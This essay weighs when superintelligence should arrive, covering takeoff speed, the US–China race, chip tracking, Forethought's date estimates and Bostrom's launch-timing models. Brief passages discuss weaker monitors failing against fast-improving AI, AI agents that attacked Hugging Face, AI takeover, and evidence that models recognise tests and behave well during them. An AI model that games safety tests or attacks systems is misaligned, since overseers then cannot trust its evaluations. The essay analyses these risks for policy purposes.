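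Kim recommends introducing provisional rules or guidelines soon instead of waiting for a perfect law. The AI Act gives some support for that. The European Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT launched, so lawmakers already had a bill to which they could add rules for general-purpose models. The simulation leaves this out because it starts counting time at ChatGPT's launch.

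## What would make an arrival date favourable?

Kim's simulation gives a rule the same value whatever year it takes effect, but the value of a real rule can depend on the year. A law that restrains five American companies in 2027 might not restrain any leading developer in 2045, if the best AI by then is Chinese. A favourable arrival date has to meet several conditions at once, and some of them improve with time while others get worse.

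### A slow takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then researchers at Oxford, set out the main case for wanting a slow takeoff, one that lasts years or decades instead of months or less. Safety researchers today have to guess what powerful AI will look like, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have years to study systems close to the powerful AI they are preparing for. The public would also see the danger coming. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think support for safety work could then match or exceed support for work on climate change, and that people might do hundreds of times as much safety work.

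Climate change is a somewhat discouraging comparison. Despite decades of public concern and an enormous research effort, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

Slow progress also has technical advantages. One way to control a powerful AI is to monitor it with weaker systems that people already trust. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that this works less well when capabilities jump quickly, because the new system may be far more capable than its monitor. The forum post *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* observes that if progress is slow, the first AI to transform the economy will be about the least capable one that could.

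But slowness has drawbacks. It gives rivals time to catch up, so several companies or countries could end up with comparable systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether that would be good. It would keep the balance of power closer to today's, and one faulty or deceptive AI would be less likely to decide everything. But more people would have dangerous systems, and the world would spend longer in a period when AI can help somebody make a pathogen but can't yet protect everyone from it.

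The risk of war may be highest at an intermediate takeoff speed. Forethought suggests that in a very fast takeoff, one country might win before its rival considered fighting, while a very slow takeoff would leave time for treaties. At speeds in between, governments might panic before they had time to negotiate.

"Slow" is also relative. The slowdown that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants would still feel fast to welfare office staff. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as one in which economic growth would roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

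At the end of 2026, the evidence on speed is unfavourable if METR is right that AI has already helped to double Anthropic's rate of improvement.

### A leader with time to spare

A developer that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety, while one that is only two weeks ahead probably won't. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues for an American lead on this basis, because the United States is already ahead and could extend its advantage, whereas a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The essay includes the caveat that the Americans might not use a large lead to slow down.

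That lead is probably shrinking. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production, and hopes to keep its models one or two years behind until then, instead of four or five. If the plan works, the American lead would be mostly gone by the mid-2030s.

A lead's effect on the risk of war is harder to predict. A country that is far behind may avoid a war it expects to lose, or it may attack because it sees no other hope. Low tension helps in either case, since a government that trusts its rival a little is less likely to treat every new model as a threat. The AI talks of autumn 2026 were a good sign, though the dispute over Taiwan continues.

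It also matters who is leading when transformative AI arrives, at least if AI does what its owners want. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, objects that people who prefer an American victory assume it would be better without arguing for it. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tries to justify that preference, but gives up several of the usual arguments. It suggests, for example, that a Chinese government nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, though it concedes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed in this way. Its remaining objection to a CCP-dominated future is that moral progress needs open debate, which liberal democracies have handled much better. It attributes this difference to the system of government, because Taiwan does well on this score with much the same cultural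 heritage as the mainland.

That reasoning favours the United States only while it stays a liberal democracy. If courts and legislators can't restrain a president today, they are unlikely to restrain one who controls superintelligence. V-Dem's finding that Congress constrains the president less than at any time in over a century therefore counts against an early date. It would also count against a later one if the decline continues.

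### Few developers and traceable chips

Safety can depend on the least careful developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of stopping when its model looks dangerous, and that the chances are independent. All of them stop with probability

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59 \quad \text{for five developers}, \qquad 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12 \quad \text{for twenty}$$

Ferguson counted about five companies in the American race. Having so few is helpful, but less so for preventing tyranny, because a handful of executives, or a president who could command them, would hold a great deal of power.

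Chips matter because officials can count them, whereas code can cross a border in seconds. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, which depend on machines made by a single Dutch company, ASML. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) calls the supply of computing power "profoundly monopolized" at key points. Inspectors who followed every advanced chip from the factory to the data centre would have an easier job than the atomic inspectors proposed in 1946, who would have had to survey uranium in a hostile country.

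No such inspectorate exists, and building one will get harder. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that includes smuggling chips, and chips from a fully Chinese supply chain would never pass through the companies that an inspectorate would start with. *China won't win the AI race* reports that the United States has lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Beijing has been refusing them because it wants its own industry to grow.

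*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if AI adds only 1 to 5 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, the technology will spread everywhere before any country gains a decisive advantage, so chips deserve less attention. That may be right about economic power, but it doesn't address how inspectors would find out whether someone is training a dangerous model.

### AI that learned from people

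The leading AI systems of 2026 were first trained to predict human writing. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* calls this lucky, because large language models (LLMs) could talk and had learned a great deal about human values long before they were capable enough to take over. Researchers can ask these models for help in making them safer, and the models' need for computing power limits how fast they can improve. Forethought makes a similar point by contrasting them with a hypothetical AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games like StarCraft and would have to be taught afterwards what people care about.

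It is possible to know what people value without valuing it, as successful con artists do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face presumably understood what a crime is. *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy* admits that most of its trust in current models comes from their being too weak to seize power if they tried. Developers also increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which is closer to the StarCraft method.

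Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain, would be hard for its makers to understand and control, but might be slow to improve itself for the same reason. That slowness could be enough of an advantage to make it preferable. Language models are also opaque, but a model that writes code can speed up AI research without understanding its own workings. Opacity therefore still makes AI hard to control, but does less to slow its improvement than hoped.

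### Which dangers come first

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. Nielsen (2024) explains it as holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating those that improve safety. On this view, the order of inventions matters more than their dates. For example, a vaccine that works against many viruses is far more useful if it arrives before someone engineers a new virus.

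Superintelligence could help contain other dangerous technologies, but some may arrive first. A later date allows more time for biological defences, but Forethought notes that it also means more years in which more people could make a biological weapon.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the dangers of remaining without superintelligence were low compared with the danger of launching it. Kenzi Amodei objected there by citing the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that might explain why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, AI is unlikely to be it, because an AI that destroyed its makers could still spread visibly through space. Some other danger would have to be ending civilisations first. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life, so the Great Filter is a weak reason to hurry AI development.

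### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's note is the most explicit attempt to combine these conditions. It covers three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the leader is almost certainly one of today's American companies, takeoff is fast, and governments have barely begun to use AI. By 2035, the leader is probably still American, and institutions have had another decade of practice. By 2045, China is as likely to lead as the United States, and takeoff is probably slower.

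The appendix estimates how good the future would be without an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. It assumes that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. Two of the people behind the note, identified only as Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the conditions above it in the table had already gone well.

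| Chance of | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good starting values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
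| Published score | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

From these scores, Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if transformative AI arrives on the middle date than on the early one, and 55 to 90 per cent more than if it arrives on the late one. The top of the second range looks too high, because Mia's four inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, while the published score is 0.14. With 0.157, her score for the middle date is 75 per cent higher than her score for the late one, instead of 93 per cent.

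Dividing each input for 2035 by the same input for another date shows where the advantage comes from.

| Advantage of 2035 from | Over 2027: Mia | Over 2027: Will | Over 2045: Mia | Over 2045: Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less extreme concentration of power | +5% | +8% | +7% | +8% |
| Other catastrophes | −1% | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Better starting values | +14% | +22% | +18% | +42% |
| Better reflection and bargaining | +10% | +21% | +38% | +4% |
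| All four multiplied | +31% | +56% | +75% | +62% |

Forethought says the main problem with the early date is extreme concentration of power, and the main problem with the late one is the influence of authoritarian governments. The numbers fit that explanation only loosely, because starting values contribute most to the advantage over 2027 in both Will's and Mia's estimates, with reflection close behind for Will. But concentration of power also affects the values row, since a hundred rulers would pass the first test and still be a narrow group. Mia also worries that people in a hurry would make the wrong values permanent.

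Mia and Will reach similar totals when comparing 2035 with 2045, but for different reasons. Mia's result comes mostly from reflection. She expects open societies to be more likely in 2035, and fears that by 2045 AI-driven propaganda will have changed people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Will's result comes mostly from starting values, partly because he thinks a Chinese victory would leave fewer people in power. He gives reflection almost the same score for both dates, and wonders whether state control of information might even protect people from harmful ideas.

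### Without the assumption about China

Mia explains her first row in enough detail to rebuild it. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, at 10, 30 and 50 per cent on the three dates. For the United States she says 85, 55 and 35 per cent. A Chinese victory brings extreme concentration of power about half the time, and an American one brings it 22, 10 or 7 per cent of the time, depending on the date. For 2035 that gives

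$$1 - (0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.10) = 0.795$$

which matches her 80 per cent. The same sum gives 76 per cent for 2027 and 73 for 2045, against her published 76 and 75.

If a Chinese victory is no more likely than an American one to end in extreme concentration, the row becomes 79, 92 and 94 per cent, now improving with every delay. The middle date's advantage over 2027 grows from 31 to about 44 per cent, so the case against the early date does not depend on distrusting China.

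The case against 2045 depends largely on the assumption about China. Changing only the first row still leaves 2035 ahead by 60 per cent, but China also affects the rows on values and reflection, and Forethought doesn't say by how much. If China is the only reason Mia's figures in those rows fall after 2035, then also holding them at their 2035 level makes the two dates almost equal. Reversing the assumption as well, so that American victories carry the 50 per cent risk and Chinese ones the lower risks, puts 2045 about 12 per cent ahead. But Mia's fear of propaganda has nothing to do with China, so some of the gap would probably remain.

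*China won't win the AI race* gives a reason to consider a reversal. The Communist Party is determined to keep power, so it might act sooner than Washington against an AI that threatened it. The post cites Chinese court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, and Beijing's refusal of American chips, as signs that Beijing will accept slower progress for the sake of other goals. American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, and faced little official pressure to slow down.

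The best objection, which the post also raises, is that officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. China has also punished people who reported real problems in public. Even if the post is right, it is mainly about preventing takeover, which Forethought's appendix leaves out. A government that is excellent at stopping a rogue AI could still use an obedient one very badly.

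Adding the risk of takeover back in makes 2027 look worse, since Forethought thinks the chance of avoiding takeover rises with later dates. But it can't easily make 2045 the best date. On Mia's inputs, if the chance of avoiding takeover in 2035 is above 57 per cent, 2035 would be the best date even if 2045 carried no risk of takeover.

The test applied to China should also be applied to American democracy. Mia estimates that the risk of a coup after an American victory falls from 22 per cent in 2027 to 10 per cent in 2035, because she expects a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world. If weakening institutions kept the risk at 22 per cent, the middle date's advantage over 2027 would shrink to about 19 per cent.

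### How much the estimates can bear

These estimates are well-organised opinions. The appendix repeatedly calls its numbers "illegible guesses", and Forethought says the early date could easily have come first if the estimates had been made on another day. Mia's scores are also three to five times Will's, so although they agree about the middle date, they disagree widely about how good the future is likely to be.

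The result depends heavily on Mia's figures for values and reflection. If 2027 had received the same figures as 2035 on these, changes of eight and five points respectively, 2035's advantage would have fallen from 31 to 4 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could settle a difference of that size. The exercise is more useful for showing what someone has to believe to prefer one date to another. For example, a person who prefers 2045 to 2035 but otherwise agrees with Mia must be much less worried about China, propaganda, or both.

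Forethought also wrote the note to help people decide where to direct their efforts, and it compares worlds where AI research is easy with worlds where it is hard. If the research is hard, automation comes late and takeoff is probably slow too. If governments instead delayed an easy technology until 2035, takeoff would not necessarily be slower, especially if chips accumulated in the meantime. So the 30 to 50 per cent is not an estimate of what a delay would gain.

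The most useful date to prepare for can therefore differ from the date to hope for. Forethought advises researchers who can start work on takeover immediately to focus on the next few years, when they can make the most difference. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly wanted safety researchers to prepare for a fast takeoff, because few people would have time to help with one, but wanted everyone to push for a slow one.

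### Is now a comparatively good time?

The strongest argument for an early arrival is that the present has advantages that may not last, even if politics becomes calmer. The leading systems learned from human writing, so they may have much more in common with people than a later kind of AI would. A few companies lead, and most of the world's advanced chips pass through places where friendly governments could count them. The leading country still has competitive elections and a free press. Many people who worry about AI safety work at the leading companies or know those who do, and Forethought expects them to lose influence if a government takes over AI development or China moves ahead.

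But hardly anyone is using these advantages. Governments could track chips but have not built a system to do it. Five companies could agree to stop more easily than twenty, but the companies are racing each other, and no American official has clear authority to halt a training run. Models that understand human values have still attacked other people's computers. An early arrival would probably also be fast, leaving officials little time to start using these advantages.

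Some of these advantages could also last longer than others. If China needs ten years to catch up in chips, the concentrated supply chain and much of the American lead could last into the early 2030s, by which time governments might have learned to use them. These two advantages are therefore a better argument against waiting until 2040 than for arriving in 2027, although the argument against waiting would not hold if a deal with China preserved them. The advantage from the current kind of AI is the exception, because a single research breakthrough could replace today's language models in any year.

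## Does waiting lower the total risk?

Some conditions for a good arrival improve with time and others get worse, so choosing a date means trading one danger for another. A simple model of this trade-off has three quantities: the risk of catastrophe if someone launched superintelligence today, the speed at which safety work reduces that risk, and the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe or death that people face until the launch. The model leaves out which country is ahead and who controls the chips.

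### The basic calculation

Let $p$ be the launch risk, which starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate of $g$ a year, and let $h$ be the background hazard. Assume that a launch either ends in catastrophe or removes every other danger for good. The chance of coming through safely after waiting $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}\,\bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr), \qquad p(t) = p_0\,e^{-gt}$$

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it.

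Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about $gp$. It costs about $h(1-p)$, because a disaster during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The gain and the cost are equal when

$$gp = h(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{h}{g+h}$$

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that level, or immediately if it is already there. The wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(g+h)}{h}\right)$$

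Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent and safety work reduces it by 10 per cent a year, or about 2 percentage points in the first year. If the background hazard is 1 per cent, waiting that year adds 0.8 points of risk, so it is worth waiting. If the hazard is 2.5 per cent, waiting adds 2 points, which cancels the reduction from safety work.

| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
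|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% |

Launching at once carries a total risk of 80 per cent in every row. Waiting therefore cuts that risk by about four-fifths when the hazard is 0.1 per cent, but by only a fifth when it is 1 per cent.

If safety work achieves nothing, $g$ is zero and waiting gains nothing. With a launch risk stuck at 20 per cent and a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 80 per cent if the launch happens today and 49 per cent if it happens in fifty years. For a similar reason, giving up superintelligence for good is never the best choice in this model. A constant hazard eventually kills everyone, so even a very dangerous launch is better than none. That result depends on the hazard never falling, and a civilisation that learned to prevent pandemics and nuclear war without superintelligence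 would have a better alternative.

Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Safety improvement here means growth in the chance of a safe launch, so $g$ itself need not equal $h$. In the middle row of the table, that chance is about 91 per cent at the best moment and is rising by 0.91 percentage points a year, which is 1 per cent of its value. The hazard is also 1 per cent, so the two models agree.

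Binder also noticed that people who agree about the launch risk can still disagree about when to launch. A government that fears destruction in a war has a higher hazard than humanity does. If its hazard is 1 per cent a year and humanity's is 0.1 per cent, the government would launch once the launch risk fell to 9 per cent, while everyone else would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 5 per cent could then do harm by persuading the government to launch about 16 years too soon.

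### What a fragile world does to the answer

War and weakening democracy, which people often cite as reasons to delay, can affect all three quantities in the model. A more dangerous world has a higher $h$, which is a reason to launch sooner. But a launch during an arms race may be riskier, and safety research may slow down if researchers in rival countries stop sharing results.

The next table starts with the 30-year case and adds one change at a time. The changes are illustrative.

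| | Launch risk today | Yearly fall | Hazard | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer world | 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 30 years | 96% |
| Background danger doubles | 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 23 years | 94% |
| Launch risk doubles too | 40% | 10% | 0.2% | 30 years | 92% |
| Safety progress also halves | 40% | 5% | 0.2% | 47 years | 88% |

Doubling both the hazard and the launch risk barely changes how long it is best to wait. Evidence that the world has become more fragile therefore shows that humanity's prospects are worse, but not whether the launch should come earlier or later.

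Slower safety progress lengthens the best wait only up to a point. In the calmer world, reducing the rate of progress, $g$, from 10 to 1 per cent raises the best wait from 30 years to 79. At 0.4 per cent or less there is no reason to wait, because safety improves too slowly to make up for the danger of waiting.

Some kinds of fragility also don't raise $h$ by much. If the aim is to protect humanity's whole future, $h$ includes only disasters that would end or permanently ruin that future. The rise in battle deaths since 2020 is terrible for the people involved, but it may have added very little to $h$.

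### An estimate for humanity as a whole

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives rough estimates of both the risk that waiting would remove and the risk it would add. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created that year would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That figure lies between the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 per cent for the risk from AI this century, which assumes a serious effort to prevent it, and the 90 per cent or more that McAleese thought the risk might be if nobody had worked on the problem. McAleese then guessed that each year of research would remove one percentage point, so the risk would approach zero in about fifty years.

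McAleese also used Ord's estimates to work out the risk of waiting. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes together, and at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. McAleese added up the dangers of this kind and got roughly 0.003 per cent a year. A year of safety research would reduce risk by more than 300 times that amount. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

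New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord gave engineered pandemics about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and gave a similar chance to unforeseen dangers. McAleese combined these into about 8 per cent, nearly as much as Ord's figure for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.08 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the percentage point that research is supposed to remove. On these numbers, launching immediately would be best only if the background risk were at least 2 per cent a year.

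Spreading the risk evenly over time is too simple, since a new technology may suddenly become dangerous when it becomes cheap. McAleese did not recommend waiting for centuries, and expected each year of safety research to help less than the last, until the benefit of another year was smaller than the risk from some new invention.

The weakest number is the estimate that safety research makes one point of progress a year. McAleese considered reasons why the research might speed up or slow down, and guessed that together they would make progress roughly linear. If the true rate were below about a twentieth of a point a year, the case for waiting would fail. Nobody has measured the rate, and measuring it would require knowing how dangerous an AI system is before anyone has built it.

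McAleese treated war mainly as a factor that makes AI more dangerous. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it could destroy the cooperation needed for a careful launch. A hardware overhang would also raise the launch risk, because cheap, powerful chips would let small teams with no safety staff build superintelligence. Waiting is less attractive if the risk of war or the hardware overhang grows over time, even if safety research keeps improving.

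### Bostrom's estimate for people alive today

Bostrom uses very similar mathematics with a much larger hazard, because he counts the deaths of existing people from every cause, including old age. They have about 40 years left on average, so he sets their hazard at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. This matches the last row of the first table, where the best wait was zero. Ordinary mortality is enough to produce this hazard, without any pessimism about war or pandemics.

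He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which implies about 1,400 more years of life on average. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 97\%$$

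This claim concerns only average lifespan, and it assumes that success would bring extreme longevity. If success added just 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch. Bostrom's next model includes it. With $m_0$ for the death rate before the launch, $m_1$ for the death rate after a successful one, and $r$ for the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best wait is

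$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

This formula differs slightly from the basic one because people still die occasionally after the launch and the years before it have some value. For a 20 per cent risk falling at a rate of 10 per cent a year, it gives a wait of about three and a half months instead of zero.

The waits below come from the same formula. Each percentage along the top is the share of the remaining launch risk that safety work removes in a year.

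| Launch risk today | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits tend to be in the middle of a row, where safety work moves at a moderate speed. Very fast work finishes soon, so a long wait is unnecessary, while very slow work reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during a long wait.

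The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, but a larger one would hardly change the result. With a 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent progress, an infinite lifespan would shorten the best wait only from 8.8 years to 8.2. But if success merely raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be about 30 years. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence defeating ageing while today's population is still alive.

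### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes how the model values those years, for example by discounting the future so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life now, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the one people already expect, rather than 35 times as much, so they are less willing to risk their lives for it.

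He also lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer, which favours an earlier date. Finally, he allows for the fact that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He models this reluctance with a moderate degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. Applying his formulas in turn to the case with a 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent yearly progress gives these results:

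| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| As above, but life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| As above, with moderate risk aversion | 9.1 years | 31% |

The length of the wait varies between versions by a factor of nearly three, but in every version the launch goes ahead with more than a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Assuming even better lives after the launch has a limited effect. In this example, even infinitely good lives would not justify launching at once if the risk were above about 52 per cent, because waiting would improve the odds of surviving to live them.

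Averages also obscure large conflicts of interest between people with different life expectancies. Under the undiscounted formula and the same 50 per cent risk, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 15 years. The 15-year figure is probably too low, because the formula spreads the risk of death evenly over life, whereas young people face very little of it for decades.

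Bostrom argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should prefer an earlier date than the average suggests, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One opposing view is that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

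Better medicine before superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying during the wait. If it doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the 8.8-year wait would become about 19 years. Critics complained that Bostrom shows how such a breakthrough would change the best date but doesn't estimate how likely one is. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. His main results still depend on treating a breakthrough as unlikely, so a reader who expects one within twenty years should want a longer wait.

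### Why a late pause may be worth more

The calculations so far assume that safety work improves at a constant rate. In Bostrom's fuller model, it speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and very slow progress after that.

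Suppose, for example, that the launch risk will be 20 per cent when AGI arrives, the background hazard is 2.5 per cent a year, and safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year until then. In the first year with AGI, that rate jumps to 100 per cent, which cuts the launch risk from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. The rate then returns to 5 per cent.

| What people do | Chance of coming through |
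|---|---|
| Launch as soon as AGI arrives | 80% |
| Delay AGI by a year, then launch as soon as it arrives | 79% |
| Build AGI on schedule, then hold back the launch for a year | 90% |

A twelve-month delay is slightly harmful before AGI but very useful after it. Bostrom summarizes the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In his multiphase examples, the best pause after AGI usually lasts from a few months to a few years. If decision-makers can also change the speed of development, it is often best to reach AGI sooner, so that more people are still alive when the productive phase begins.

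The case for hurrying towards AGI depends on this burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes will happen. Working with the real system should help, as crash tests on a finished car reveal things that drawings don't. But a crash test doesn't endanger the whole world, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might be dangerous even inside the laboratory. The advice also requires somebody to pause when the temptation to continue is strongest, with rivals perhaps only months behind. If that pause is unlikely, speeding up beforehand brings the dangerous launch closer.

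The best pause would also be shorter if near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials but new weapons don't.

### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's most elaborate model replaces a launch date fixed in advance with a rule for responding to safety tests, so the decision can take account of what researchers find when they examine the system. When AGI first arrives, its launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and nobody knows which. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system whose current risk is 30 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test.

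If we ignore the safety work done between tests, we can calculate how much such a test would change the estimated risk. The starting estimate is 50 per cent, the average of the seven possible risks. One pass would lower it to about 20 per cent, and a second to 12. A failure on the first test would raise it to 80. The best policy is to launch fairly soon after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. A fixed pause can't respond to test results in this way. In most of Bostrom's cases, the expected delay is short but not zero.

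These numbers apply only if a dangerous system cannot cheat. If it can recognise a test and behave well during it, it may pass every time, and a run of passes would then be weak evidence that it is safe. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's own research, that current AI systems are beginning to recognise when they are being tested. He uses this evidence to challenge a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that everyone would know if such powerful AI existed, but the problem is at least as serious for a policy of setting the date by test results.

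### The objection from footnote 21

Bostrom's models treat a catastrophe as the death of everyone, but he says in footnote 21 that the risk could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One critic used this to point out that, in the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies is as good as a certainty that 97 per cent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations would find the first even worse, because in the second the survivors could have children and rebuild.

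Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk. It shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and the later models add other considerations. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances still produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some people think is bad in itself.

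The first reply is fair about the 97 per cent figure, but the critic answered that the later models have the same problem with lower numbers. With a 50 per cent starting risk and 5 per cent progress, the best launch still carries a 32 per cent risk. If that risk is replaced with the certain death of 32 per cent of humanity, the launch still does not sound like good policy. The distinction between killing and allowing death also helps less than it might, because whoever launches superintelligence is doing something to people who have not agreed to it. As for inequality, few people would prefer a high chance that everyone dies merely because it treats everyone the same.

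The comparison shows that adding up expected years of life leaves out something most people care about a great deal, though it does not refute the arithmetic.

Another objection is that death may not be the worst outcome. AI could let a few people keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a model that values failure at zero can't represent a future worse than that. Including such futures would favour a longer wait if safety work made them less likely. However, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

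### The people who do not exist yet

The most common complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this in the title and the text, and postpones the impersonal analysis to later work. Critics answered that this choice settles the question in advance, because accepting a large risk of extinction is an unsurprising conclusion if only the lives of existing people matter and only superintelligence can greatly extend them.

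In the discussion that followed, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral view, or deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives each theory seats according to how credible it seems. His earlier papers worked out what follows from the impersonal view, and he sees value in doing the same for the person-affecting view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

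His critics pointed to nuclear waste, which governments plan to contain for centuries, as evidence that people do care about those who come later. Both observations are true, and they suggest that most people hold something between the two views. It is possible to estimate what such a mixture would imply. One reader proposed that existing people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Here is what happens in the case with a 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent yearly progress:

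| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the life expectancy of existing people | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, but they give up a tenth of it for future generations | 22 years | 16% |
| Only humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year | 64 years | 2% |

All the rows make the same assumptions about AI and safety research. Giving modest weight to future people more than doubles the wait and halves the risk, while caring only about humanity's survival multiplies the wait by seven. But in the last row, most adults alive today would die before the launch, and the calculation gives their deaths no weight as long as other people replace them.

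The impersonal view doesn't always favour such long delays. If humanity faced a background hazard of 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the best wait on that view would also be about 22 years. So someone who cares only about the long future but expects engineered plagues might choose the same date as someone who cares mostly about people alive now.

### What people want, and whether anyone has asked them

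Haggstrom, a mathematician who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences, objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would question the sanity of whoever was asking. Bostrom's analysis tends to favour an earlier launch for people of Haggstrom's age, 58, than for younger people, but Haggstrom finds the conclusion abhorrent.

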